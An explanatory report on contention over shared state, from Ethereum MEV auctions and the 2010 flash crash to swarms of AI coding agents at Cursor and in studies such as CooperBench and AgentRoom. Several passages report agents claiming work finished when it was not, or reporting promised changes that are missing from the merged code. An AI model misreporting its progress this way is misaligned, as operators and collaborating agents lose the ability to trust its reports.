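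Running transactions one at a time prevents lost updates, but their order still decides who gains. Suppose a smart contract holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays at one million. Ana sends $100 and should receive 90.9 tokens. A bot detects her pending order and buys $100 worth first, which raises the price, so Ana gets only 75.8 tokens. The bot then sells its tokens back for $118, making $18 at Ana's expense. Traders call this a sandwich attack. The result is still correct by Kung and Robinson's definition, because it matches one possible order of the trades.

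### Bidding to go first

Until 2022, miners competed to add each new block to Ethereum. The winning miner could put the block's transactions in any order, and usually put those offering the highest fees first, so anyone could pay for an earlier place.

Suppose a token costs $900 on one exchange while a buyer on another is offering $1,000. Two bots detect the $100 gain, and whichever trades first will get it. Bot A offers the miner $5 to process its trade first, B offers $10, and they keep raising their bids until A reaches $90 and B stops at $88. A pays the miner $90 and keeps $10.

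The loser pays too, because miners charge for failed transactions. If failing costs 30% of the bid, B pays about $26, and the miner collects $116 from a $100 opportunity. The bids can pass $100, because a bot that would lose $30 by stopping at $100 loses only $10 if it wins at $110.

In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded contests like this on Ethereum for nine months. One began in November 2018, when someone offered ten times the market price for an obscure token, probably by mistake. Two bots competing for a gain of about $267 placed 85 bids in under 14 seconds. Winning at the final bid would have cost roughly $340, but the miner's block included a bid from about five seconds into the contest, so the winner paid about $5. The loser's failed transaction used 30% as much computation as the winner's, the same proportion as in the example above.

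The winning bots usually kept most of the money, and miners got less. Across 138,948 trades that guaranteed a gain, the winning bot kept a median of 65%, and most of these opportunities attracted only one bot. Even when bots bid against each other, the winners kept more than half of the gain on average. Daian and colleagues suggest that the bots were in effect cooperating by not pushing bids too high. These figures leave out what bots spent on failed attempts, so their true share was somewhat lower. Daian and colleagues put the total gains at more than $6 million, which is a minimum because they counted only one kind of trade on a few exchanges.

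Daian and colleagues called the money that miners could make by controlling transactions miner extractable value, or MEV. If old blocks contained enough MEV, miners could profit by rebuilding them with the transactions in a different order, which would undo other people's completed trades. The researchers calculated that enough money was already at stake to make this a realistic threat.

### Private auctions and their gatekeepers

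The bidding wars also wasted shared capacity, because bots flooded the network with bids and failed transactions took up space in blocks. In January 2021 Flashbots, an organisation set up to reduce the harm from MEV, released software that moved the bidding into a private auction. A bot sends a sealed bundle, which is a fixed sequence of transactions with a fee attached. A server called a relay passes the bundles to miners, who choose the most profitable. Losing bundles never reach the ledger, so they use no space there and their senders pay nothing.

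In an independent audit, *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022) estimate that miners with 97.6% of Ethereum's computing power had joined the private auction by May 2021. Ethereum's fees fell sharply that April and rose again from September, when fewer people were using the auction. Weintraub and colleagues suspect that fees and use of the auction are connected, but many other things affect fees.

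The auction did not stop bots from exploiting other traders. By March 2022, Weintraub and colleagues had found about 486,000 sandwich attacks that went through Flashbots, nearly half of all those they detected since May 2020. Large miners were earning more than twice as much as before they joined Flashbots, while the bots' share had shrunk. This may be because bots could no longer see each other's bids, which made it harder to keep their own bids low.

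The system also let one organisation, Flashbots, decide who could take part. Flashbots ran the only relay, reviewed every applicant and could permanently ban a miner who altered a bundle. The threat of a ban protected bots from miners who might copy their trades.

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced miners with validators, who take turns proposing blocks. Most validators now leave ordering transactions to specialists called builders. A builder collects bundles of transactions, assembles a block and offers the proposer a payment to use it. Because builders bid against each other, proposers initially kept most of their combined profit with builders, about 90% according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

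That competition soon narrowed. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but by September 2024 two builders made 87.7% of blocks. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared market shares. From January 2024 to April 2025, the index was equivalent to a market of about three equal-sized builders, compared with about eight equal-sized miners before the 2022 change.

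Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to private deals. Builders need exclusive access to some bots' bundles to outbid their rivals, but bots prefer to send bundles to builders who already win often. Between September 2023 and August 2025, just 75 exclusive streams of transactions supplied 71% of builders' trading revenue. Later in that period, the leading builders held their position even when income from exclusive streams varied.

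Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from proposers leads to concentration by design. They have no comparable market with a different design, so their data are better evidence of how the leaders got ahead than of whether concentration was inevitable. The market was still highly concentrated in December 2025. With so few builders, one company's failure can disrupt the network, and a few companies could keep somebody's transactions out of most blocks.

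### Spam where writing is cheap

Base and OP Mainnet are networks that process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. They hide waiting transactions to protect users from sandwich attacks, but this also keeps bots from finding profitable trades in advance. Many bots therefore send transactions without knowing whether there is a profit to be made. Each transaction checks prices on dozens of exchanges when it runs, and trades only if it finds a profit.

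Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) counted a transaction as spam if it checked prices at least four times and moved no tokens. By that measure, spam used about 57% of OP Mainnet's computing capacity but paid only 9% of its fees. On Base in February 2025, spam used 56% of capacity and paid 14% of fees. Base had greatly expanded its capacity over the previous few months, and spam had taken up almost all of the increase.

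One bot on Base failed about 350 times for every success, and one of its successful trades earned 12 cents. If every success earned that much, the bot would break even at a cost of 0.034 cents per attempt. If each attempt cost one cent, it would need to succeed about once in every 12 tries.

The same reasoning applies to all the bots together. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, assume that anyone can send spam and that bots keep adding attempts until there is no profit left. In a simplified version of their model, if the available opportunities are worth *r* dollars and each attempt costs *c* dollars, the number of attempts settles at

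n = r/c

With $100 of opportunities an hour, bots would make 10,000 attempts if each cost one cent, or 100,000 if each cost a tenth of a cent, as long as the network had room for them. The bots collectively gain nothing from the extra 90,000 attempts, but every computer on the network has to process them. The real market is less open than the model assumes. Flashbots traced more than 80% of Base's spam to two operators, who may have been making a substantial profit.

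*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* independently found levels similar to those reported by Flashbots, which had an interest in finding a serious problem because it was proposing a new auction as the solution. Bots looking for price differences used 51% of capacity on Base and 55% on OP Mainnet in early 2025. They used about 7% on Arbitrum, a similar network that already had a meaningful minimum price. The networks differ in other ways, so the minimum price may not explain the whole gap.

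Base has since tried several remedies. In July 2025 it began dividing each two-second block into shorter steps, with little room for large transactions in the early ones. Wu and Öz found in *To Wait or To Probe* that many of the bots that searched most broadly then left. Those that remained ran smaller searches but sent more than four times as many attempts each, so total failures barely changed. From June 2025 to February 2026, they counted 986 million failed attempts, which used 20.9% of Base's capacity, and 21 million successful trades, which used 1.3%.

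In December 2025, Base introduced a minimum price for computation and then raised it four times. Wang and colleagues compared average daily use before and after each step. The prices are in gwei per unit of computation, where one gwei is a billionth of a unit of Ethereum's currency.

| New minimum price | Change in spam | Change in other use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 (5 December) | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 (18 December) | −55% | +19% |
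| 0.001 (23 January) | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 (3 February) | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 (20 February) | −20% | −3% |

Spam rebounded after the third and fourth steps, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities. In the model, more opportunities raise *r*, which can outweigh a higher *c*. Over the whole period, though, spam fell from 27% of capacity to about 10%, and it was mostly below 10% from March to June 2026. Evidence from Arbitrum is weaker because other use fell too. In the 90 days after Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026, spam fell by 23% and other use by 16%.

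A minimum price affects bots much more than ordinary users because bots write so often. A commenter on Wu and Öz's article calculated that a simple payment on Base still cost only about 0.04 cents at the highest minimum. Unlike the timer on r/place, a price per write also works against someone with many accounts, because splitting the attempts among them does not reduce the total cost.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

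Conventional financial markets also have a shared state, the order book, which lists all current offers to buy and sell. The Chicago exchange where the crash began fills the offers with the best price first, and fills offers at the same price in order of arrival. Speed is therefore valuable, and high-frequency traders use programs that can react within milliseconds.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows an index of 500 large US companies. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this account from the two US market regulators.

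Under this rule, other programs' trading could make the program sell faster. If investors traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders passed another 10,000 back and forth among themselves, it would try to sell 1,800, although no new buyers had appeared. The regulators called this rapid passing "hot potato" trading. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

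The E-mini's price fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28, after a final sharp drop that lasted about half a second, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

### What caused the crash, and did the pause end it?

Waddell & Reed, which sold the contracts, said its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume and did not disrupt the market, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. That comparison makes the sale look small because total volume includes every contract that traders passed back and forth. During the fall, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, while net sales by all the investors who were mainly selling totaled about 80,000. The program accounted for roughly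 44% of those net sales, which makes it a plausible major cause but not the only one. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders also rejected the regulators' explanation.

Kirilenko and colleagues argue that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not start it. The traders behind the 16 accounts they studied managed their holdings during the fall much as they had on the previous three days. Those holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. But the traders often took the last offers at a given price before slower traders could, which pushed the price further in the direction it was already moving. The regulators' account drew on an early version of this analysis, so the analysis does not independently confirm that account. The data are also confidential, so other researchers may never be able to check the results.

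In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this kind of manipulation in 2016, but how much his orders affected prices that day is still disputed.

The timing suggests that the pause helped. The sale continued until 2:51, so prices recovered while the program was still selling. However, the pause was designed to start after an extreme fall, when bargain hunters might have pushed prices back up anyway, and one crash isn't enough evidence to tell whether the pause caused the recovery.

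The pause also covered only the E-mini. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities were made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The regulators' advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

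## What happens when hundreds of AI agents edit one codebase?

Unlike the trading bots, which had rival owners and good reason to obstruct each other, the agents in a coding swarm work for one operator toward one goal. Their edits still conflict, and the conflicts multiply as the swarm grows. The most detailed evidence comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's Wilson Lin published three reports on its swarms in 2026, and the last reverses a conclusion of the first.

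### From a shared file to planners and workers

In Cursor's early tests, a single agent tried to write a web browser from scratch. It lost track of the task and often claimed to be finished when it was far from done. Cursor then gave several agents equal status and a shared file showing who was working on what, which they were supposed to lock before claiming a task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin compares the twenty to one to three agents instead and adds that more prompting did not help.

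A lock that every agent needs limits the output of the whole group, because only one agent can hold it at a time. If each agent needs the lock for a share *s* of its working time, the group can do at most 1/*s* times the work of one agent. If the lock alone limited 20 agents to the output of two or three, each must have needed it for between a third and a half of its working time.

Cursor next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which rejects a write if the data has changed since the agent read it. The system broke down less often and agents spent less time waiting, but they kept to small, safe changes. None of them took on the hard parts of the browser, and work went on for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the agents' lack of hierarchy.

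Cursor therefore gave agents different roles. A planner wrote the whole plan, an executor handed out the work to other agents, and a judge decided whether to run another round. The slowest worker held up each one, and agents headed in the wrong direction could not correct themselves until the next round. Cursor then combined planning and execution in one agent, which had so many duties that it slept at random, would not hand out more than a few tasks, and declared the project complete too early.

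In the design that lasted, a root planner divides up the project and can pass any part of it to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Planners write no code. Each worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the code, and sends its planner a report that includes any concerns or surprises. Workers do not communicate with each other.

At first, all finished work also had to pass through an integrator, a central agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. Hundreds of workers waited for it, so Cursor removed it. The swarm then peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. At that pace, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit. Lin concluded at the time that workers could handle conflicts themselves.

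The browser swarm ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin described the result as almost entirely runnable, but later wrote that it fell far short of polished software.

Cursor also found that it had to tolerate some errors. When it required every commit to be error-free, one typo could stop the whole swarm. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix the same error and overwrite each other's repairs. Once Cursor relaxed the rule, the error rate stayed low and steady because some agent soon fixed each error. Lin suggests keeping a separate copy of the code for release that an agent regularly cleans up.

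The agents also competed for hardware. Hundreds of them were compiling the browser at the same time on one machine, and the disk could not keep up. In a later run, agents split the browser into many self-contained packages, so they spent much less time waiting for the compiler. The swarm worked several times as fast, though that run also had new instructions, so the split may not account for all of the improvement.

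### Why collisions grow faster than the swarm

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 files and each agent edits five of them, chosen at random. The chance that two agents have no file in common is

(995/1000) × (994/999) × (993/998) × (992/997) × (991/996) ≈ 0.975

so they overlap with a probability of about 2.5%. That seems harmless, but a group of *n* agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, of which about one overlaps. Three hundred agents form 44,850 pairs, of which about 1,100 overlap. The swarm is 30 times as large, but it has about 1,000 times as many overlaps. A typical agent in the group of ten has only a one in five chance of overlapping with anybody, while a typical agent among the 300 overlaps with about seven others.

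Most codebases have a few files that many changes touch, such as a list of all the packages, so real agents do not choose files at random. The last column of the table assumes that half of the agents edit one such file.

| Agents | Pairs of agents | Overlapping pairs, random files | Pairs that share the popular file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 123 | 1,225 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 1,112 | 11,175 |
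| 1,000 | 499,500 | 12,388 | 124,750 |

With 300 agents, a single popular file produces ten times as many overlaps as random choice does across the whole codebase.

Overlapping edits don't always conflict, because Git can combine changes to different parts of a file. The calculation also assumes that everyone works at the same time. Even so, the conflict rate between agents on real projects is much higher than 2.5%. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) tested 747 pairs of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, that AI agents had made at about the same time. Merging failed because of conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents. These rates may be higher than the calculated one partly because some files are edited more often than others. Many real projects also have far fewer than 1,000 files.

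Giving each agent its own files would not prevent every conflict. Suppose one agent starts from Monday's version of the code and edits file X. Someone else changes X on Tuesday. Another agent starts from Wednesday's version and edits only file Y. When Git combines the two agents' versions, it compares both with Monday's code and finds two conflicting changes to X, although only one of the agents edited that file. Subramanian (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 167 conflicts between agents' pull requests and found that in 79 of them, the two agents had edited different files. Subramanian was able to isolate each agent's own changes in 48 of these cases, and all 48 conflicts disappeared. Agents can avoid many such conflicts by updating their copy of the code more often.

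### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor later redesigned its swarm and tested it against the old one. The task, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, was to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust, using only SQLite's 835-page manual. The agents had no access to SQLite, its source code, its tests or the internet. Lin graded their work with a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know the suite existed, and Cursor checked the code and the runs afterwards for cheating.

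Lin ran both swarms with the same time limit and the same four combinations of models. Two combinations used a single model for all the work, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5. In the other two, a more expensive model, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, planned the work and a cheaper one, Composer 2.5, carried out the tasks. After four hours, the new swarm answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and the old one answered 11% to 77%. The new swarm later reached 100% with all four combinations.

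The difference was greatest with Grok 4.5, where the old swarm got so out of control that Cursor paused it within two hours.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | just under 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

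In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the file with the most conflicts, which accounted for about a tenth of the total. The rate of conflicts was still rising when Cursor paused the run.

Much of the fall in conflicts came from the fall in commits. The old swarm had roughly one conflict per commit. If the new swarm kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, with at most one conflict for every two commits. Conflicts per commit may therefore have fallen by about half, though the drop could be larger because Lin gives only an upper limit on conflicts in the new run.

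The greater improvement was in how few commits the new swarm needed to reach a score of 80%. Lin thinks most of the old swarm's commits were busywork, and the size of the finished programs supports this. With Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old swarm's program had 64,305 lines of code and the new swarm's had 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old swarm scored 97% with 19,013 lines, and the new one scored 100% with 4,645.

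Lin reports that the new system peaks at about 1,000 commits a second, 3,600 times the browser swarm's peak rate. But the new Grok 4.5 run averaged only about eight commits a minute during the period Lin compared. Its low number of conflicts is therefore weak evidence of how well the design works at full speed.

There is also reason for caution because Cursor evaluated its own system, and Lin reports only one run of the old design and one of the new for each combination of models. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model produced runaway spirals unlike any from the other models. Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead because it had no time to adjust the prompts for Sol. The new design may therefore need adjusting for each new model.

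Dividing the work between a planner and a cheaper worker model saved a lot of money, because workers used most of the tokens in every run. The cheapest new run, with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, cost $1,339, while the run with GPT-5.5 alone cost $10,565. The Composer 2.5 workers accounted for $411 of the first total, and the GPT-5.5 workers for $9,373 of the second.

### What Cursor changed

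The old swarm's worst problem was duplicate design. Two planners unaware of each other would build the same thing in different ways, and the old Grok 4.5 run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and never to leave two subplanners to decide the same question.

Some planners did know about each other but kept changing the same files back and forth. Like Ana and Ben, who wanted different balances in the same account, they disagreed about what the shared state should be, and Lin notes that merging software can't settle a disagreement. The new swarm's agents record their decisions in shared design documents. Suppose one planner decides that the program will store dates as numbers and records this in a document. Any code that relies on the decision carries a reference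 to the document, which the compiler checks. If another planner has recorded that dates are text, a reconciler merges the two documents into one decision, and the references lead to the code that has to change. The *Mona Lisa* group on r/place similarly used its blueprints to record its agreements with its neighbours.

When workers ran into an ordinary merge conflict, they had to understand another agent's task before they could combine the two changes. They were bad at this and usually overwrote the other change or abandoned their own. In the new swarm, a neutral agent that wrote neither change resolves the conflict. This reverses Lin's earlier conclusion that workers could handle conflicts themselves, and it brings back part of the integrator's job. All work had to pass through the integrator, but the neutral agent steps in only when changes conflict.

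Popular files also tended to grow, because each agent added a little code and no agent was responsible for keeping them short. Workers can now flag an oversized file, and the system then blocks new commits while an outside agent splits it. The block works like a lock, but the system imposes it for this one job, so workers don't have to remember to release it. If 150 agents edit one file, 11,175 pairs of agents share that file. Splitting it into ten parts would reduce the number of pairs sharing a file to about 1,100 if each agent needed only one part, chosen at random.

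Agents were also reluctant to change core code, even when it needed changing. Lin thinks they had learned this caution from working on existing codebases alongside people. An agent in the new swarm is allowed to break core code if it judges the change worthwhile, as long as it keeps the change focused and leaves a comment explaining it. Any code that depends on the old design then fails to compile, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and update their work. The earlier rule that every commit must be free of errors would have prevented this. The method also relies on the compiler to detect the problem, and a compiler will usually catch a renamed function but not one that keeps its name and starts returning different results.

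Two further additions help agents learn from each other's mistakes. The first is a set of reviewing agents, some of which see everything a worker did while others see only the finished code. They get different information because no single kind of review catches every error. The second is a folder of advice called the Field Guide, which the agents maintain themselves. Every new agent automatically receives its index, and the agents must choose what is worth keeping because the number of lines is limited.

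Cursor did not test these changes separately. The old and new swarms differed in all of them, and the new swarm also used version control software that Cursor had written to replace Git. The SQLite results are good evidence that the changes helped in combination, but they do not show which ones mattered. Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a lot.

Cursor tried some of its earlier changes one at a time, such as replacing the lock and removing the integrator, but Lin gives no side-by-side measurements for these, and Cursor also changed models during that period. The combination of models was the only factor that Cursor varied separately in the SQLite experiment.

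The SQLite experiment also doesn't show that a swarm does better than one agent, because it compared swarms only with other swarms. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on other programs, in which helpers raised an agent's score by only about one to five percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

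Carlini set 16 Claude agents to write a compiler and gave them no planner. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

Locks worked for Carlini's agents although they had failed for Cursor's 20. One likely reason is that Cursor's agents all needed the same lock on one coordination file, while each of Carlini's locks covered a single task. An agent that held one for hours delayed only agents that wanted that task, and those agents could pick another. When two agents tried to claim the same task, Git rejected the later claim, so the agents did not have to judge whether a lock was free. Carlini also used a newer model, which may have helped.

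Carlini's locks could prevent duplicated work only when there were separate tasks for agents to claim. A suite with hundreds of failing tests provided plenty, but compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task until Carlini used an established compiler to split it up. Even then, some pairs of files worked individually but failed together, so Carlini needed another technique to find them.

Some agents had specialised jobs. One looked for duplicated code and combined it, because the agents often rewrote functions that already existed. Another criticised the overall design and made structural changes. These two agents dealt with much the same problems as Cursor's rules for planners, but after the duplicates had appeared.

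Near the end of Carlini's 16-agent project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that stopped commits from breaking working code. Cursor had required code with no errors at all, and that rule brought its swarm of hundreds to a halt. A requirement that suits 16 agents may not suit hundreds, though Cursor's rule was also stricter.

Carlini only partly fixed the compiler's remaining problems. The compiler still needed the established one for one step in starting Linux on common PC processors, and it produced slow code. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed its source code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

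### A thousand agents and one theorem

Larger swarms have since worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of its agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents also duplicated work.

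The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others. Agents could use the map to find statements that were ready to prove. Each statement and each proof had its own file, so the agents could work in parallel without editing the same files. They finished in 11 days with 13 million lines of code, and a researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise.

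In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents had produced the proof again without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each had its own copy of the code and submitted finished proofs to a shared version, where software checked them. The agents claimed tasks and exchanged notes through a shared database. The run took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the September run and produced a proof a seventh as long.

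The database did the job that Cursor's lock file had failed to do. It is built to handle many writes at once and can record a claim in milliseconds, so no agent has to wait while another thinks. Limited computing capacity was a bigger obstacle. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the run with 1,000 agents, it gave each agent a separate virtual machine.

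The 1,000 agents also started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. They ran on a newer model too. The gains in speed and length therefore can't be credited to the number of agents or the way they were organised.

A formal proof is also easier to divide among agents than most software. Once agents agree on a statement, they can rely on it without knowing how another agent proved it, and Lean rejects any invalid proof. In ordinary software, two versions of a function can match the same written description and still behave differently. Agents working on mathematics can also define the same concept in incompatible ways, but Anthropic had supplied the definitions used in the 60 statements.

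## Which tools help small groups of AI agents work on the same files?

Cursor changed many things in its swarms at once, so its results don't show which changes mattered. Researchers have run better-controlled experiments with small groups, comparing agents with and without the ability to message each other, see each other's files or claim work.

### Two agents did worse than one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. Each task involves adding two features to the same code. The researchers wrote combined solutions to prove that the features are compatible, but in 77% of the tasks, separately written solutions conflict when merged.

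Two agents get one feature each and work on separate copies of the code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's work. Software then merges the two copies, and the pair passes only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent adds both features, so no merge is needed.

| Model | Tasks passed by one agent | Tasks passed by two agents |
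|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, pairs passed 46% fewer tasks than single agents.

Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 tasks. Two agents succeeded 69% of the time, three 47% and four 30%. Success would probably fall anyway if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. But if every feature had the same independent chance of success, a 69% rate for two agents would imply 57% for three and 47% for four, well above the actual results.

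### What the agents told each other

Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, which had almost no effect on success. On average, pairs passed 17.1% of tasks with messages and 17.6% without. Messages did help agents avoid merge conflicts, which occurred in 29% of pairs where an agent stated its plan in the first message and in 52% of other pairs.

In one failed task, two agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to write. They were changing a function that groups items in a list, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same place, and the other an option that reverses the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent made the function ignore capitalization by default, as its instructions required. The second reported the opposite default, and neither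 noticed. Khatua and colleagues think that one message stating the correct default would have prevented the failure.

Agents also reported finishing promised changes that were missing from the merged code. One said it had added two settings, but the merged code contained only one. Another said it had added a check at lines 100 to 104, but the check was missing after the merge. Their partners couldn't verify these claims because each agent was working on a separate copy. The published examples don't always make clear whether the agent never wrote the code or the merge dropped it.

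In another task, an agent warned its partner that copying its work would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add "the COMPLETE section", including the first agent's part, and the partner's faulty version ended up in the merged code. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu had expected agents that could speak English to coordinate well, but found that their fluency often hid failures.

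Khatua and colleagues classified the failures by symptom and by underlying cause. GPT-5 labelled the visible symptoms, such as duplicated work or unanswered questions, in every failed run. Human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 sampled runs. The researchers then read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner weren't carrying it out | 42% |
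| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | Agents left out key information or didn't answer questions | 26% |

With only 50 runs, each share has a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the causes is uncertain.

### When edits combine but the code is wrong

CooperBench's agents worked separately and merged their work at the end. Agents can instead merge continuously by using a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a format in which simultaneous edits always combine into one version. Automerge's counter, which adds up Ana's and Ben's deposits, is a simple example.

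In a CRDT for text, every character has a permanent identifier. When someone types a word, the software records which character the word follows instead of the word's position in the file, so the word appears in the right place even if somebody else has added text above it. If two people type at the same spot, a fixed rule decides whose text comes first. All copies that have received the same edits therefore contain the same text, whatever order the edits arrived in.

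This prevents lost updates, but the combined text can still be wrong. Suppose two agents each add one line to a program at the same time:

```
delay = 5
wait(delay)
```

One agent wrote the first line with the delay in minutes, and another wrote the second as if it were in seconds. The CRDT keeps both lines unchanged, and the program runs without an error message but waits five seconds instead of five minutes.

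*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested a CRDT with up to five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent outlines a program, leaving gaps for the others to fill. To claim a gap, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and checks that its name is still there. If two agents claim the same gap, the CRDT keeps only one name. The check works only if both claims arrive during the wait, but Pugachev reports that half of all updates took 50 milliseconds or longer.

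The agents built six small web applications, each 50 times in parallel and 50 times one step after another, for a total of 600 runs.

| Application | Change in time when agents worked in parallel | Change in length of code |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | −7% | +10% |
| Text editor | −7% | −12% |
| Dashboard | +29% | +98% |
| Work timer | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | +39% | +189% |

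Pugachev attributes the slowdowns mainly to the extra code, because the parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six applications. But the dashboard still took 29% longer with parallel agents. Working in parallel may also have caused the extra code, if agents separately wrote code that they could have shared. A language model rated the parallel programs 25% higher for efficiency but 8% lower for code quality.

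No merge failed in any of the 600 runs, but some merged programs defined the same thing twice or used incompatible types of data. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5% to 10% had such problems. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5% to 10%, so the true rate is unclear.

### Claiming files and announcing work

CodeCRDT's agents learned about each other's work mainly by watching the shared text change. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) gave agents a shared folder that merges edits with a CRDT, along with tools for claiming a file, seeing who has claimed what and posting notes. An agent can't claim a file that another agent has already claimed, but it can still edit the file.

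In the main test, agents had ten minutes to build a financial ledger with at least 15 files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 0 to 1, and two other models ranked a sample of them similarly. The table gives average scores, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Set-up | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with separate copies | 0.46 (12) | 0.38 (12) |
| One agent | 0.54 (32) | 0.53 (35) |
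| Two agents with a shared folder | 0.58 (11) | 0.66 (7) |
| Shared folder and instructions to collaborate | 0.59 (7) | 0.58 (6) |
| Shared folder, instructions and tools | 0.67 (14) | 0.66 (17) |

Two agents with separate copies did worse than one. When both wrote a file with the same name, the merge kept only the later one, a lost update. Cho and Lee also had Sonnet agents work in sequence: one analysed the requirements, the next designed the program and the last wrote it. This scored only 0.33 in six runs.

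The abstract of *AgentRoom* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reported that removing the tools but keeping the shared folder lost most of the gain. The project's website, *AgentRoom* (2026), attributed to the tools 86% of Sonnet's improvement from 0.58 with only a shared folder to 0.67 with the full system. The full paper no longer gives a percentage, because Cho and Lee ran the version without tools only seven times, and the margin of error is about twice as large as the gain from adding them. Haiku did as well with only a shared folder as with the full system. The tools may have helped Sonnet, but the experiment is too small to show how much.

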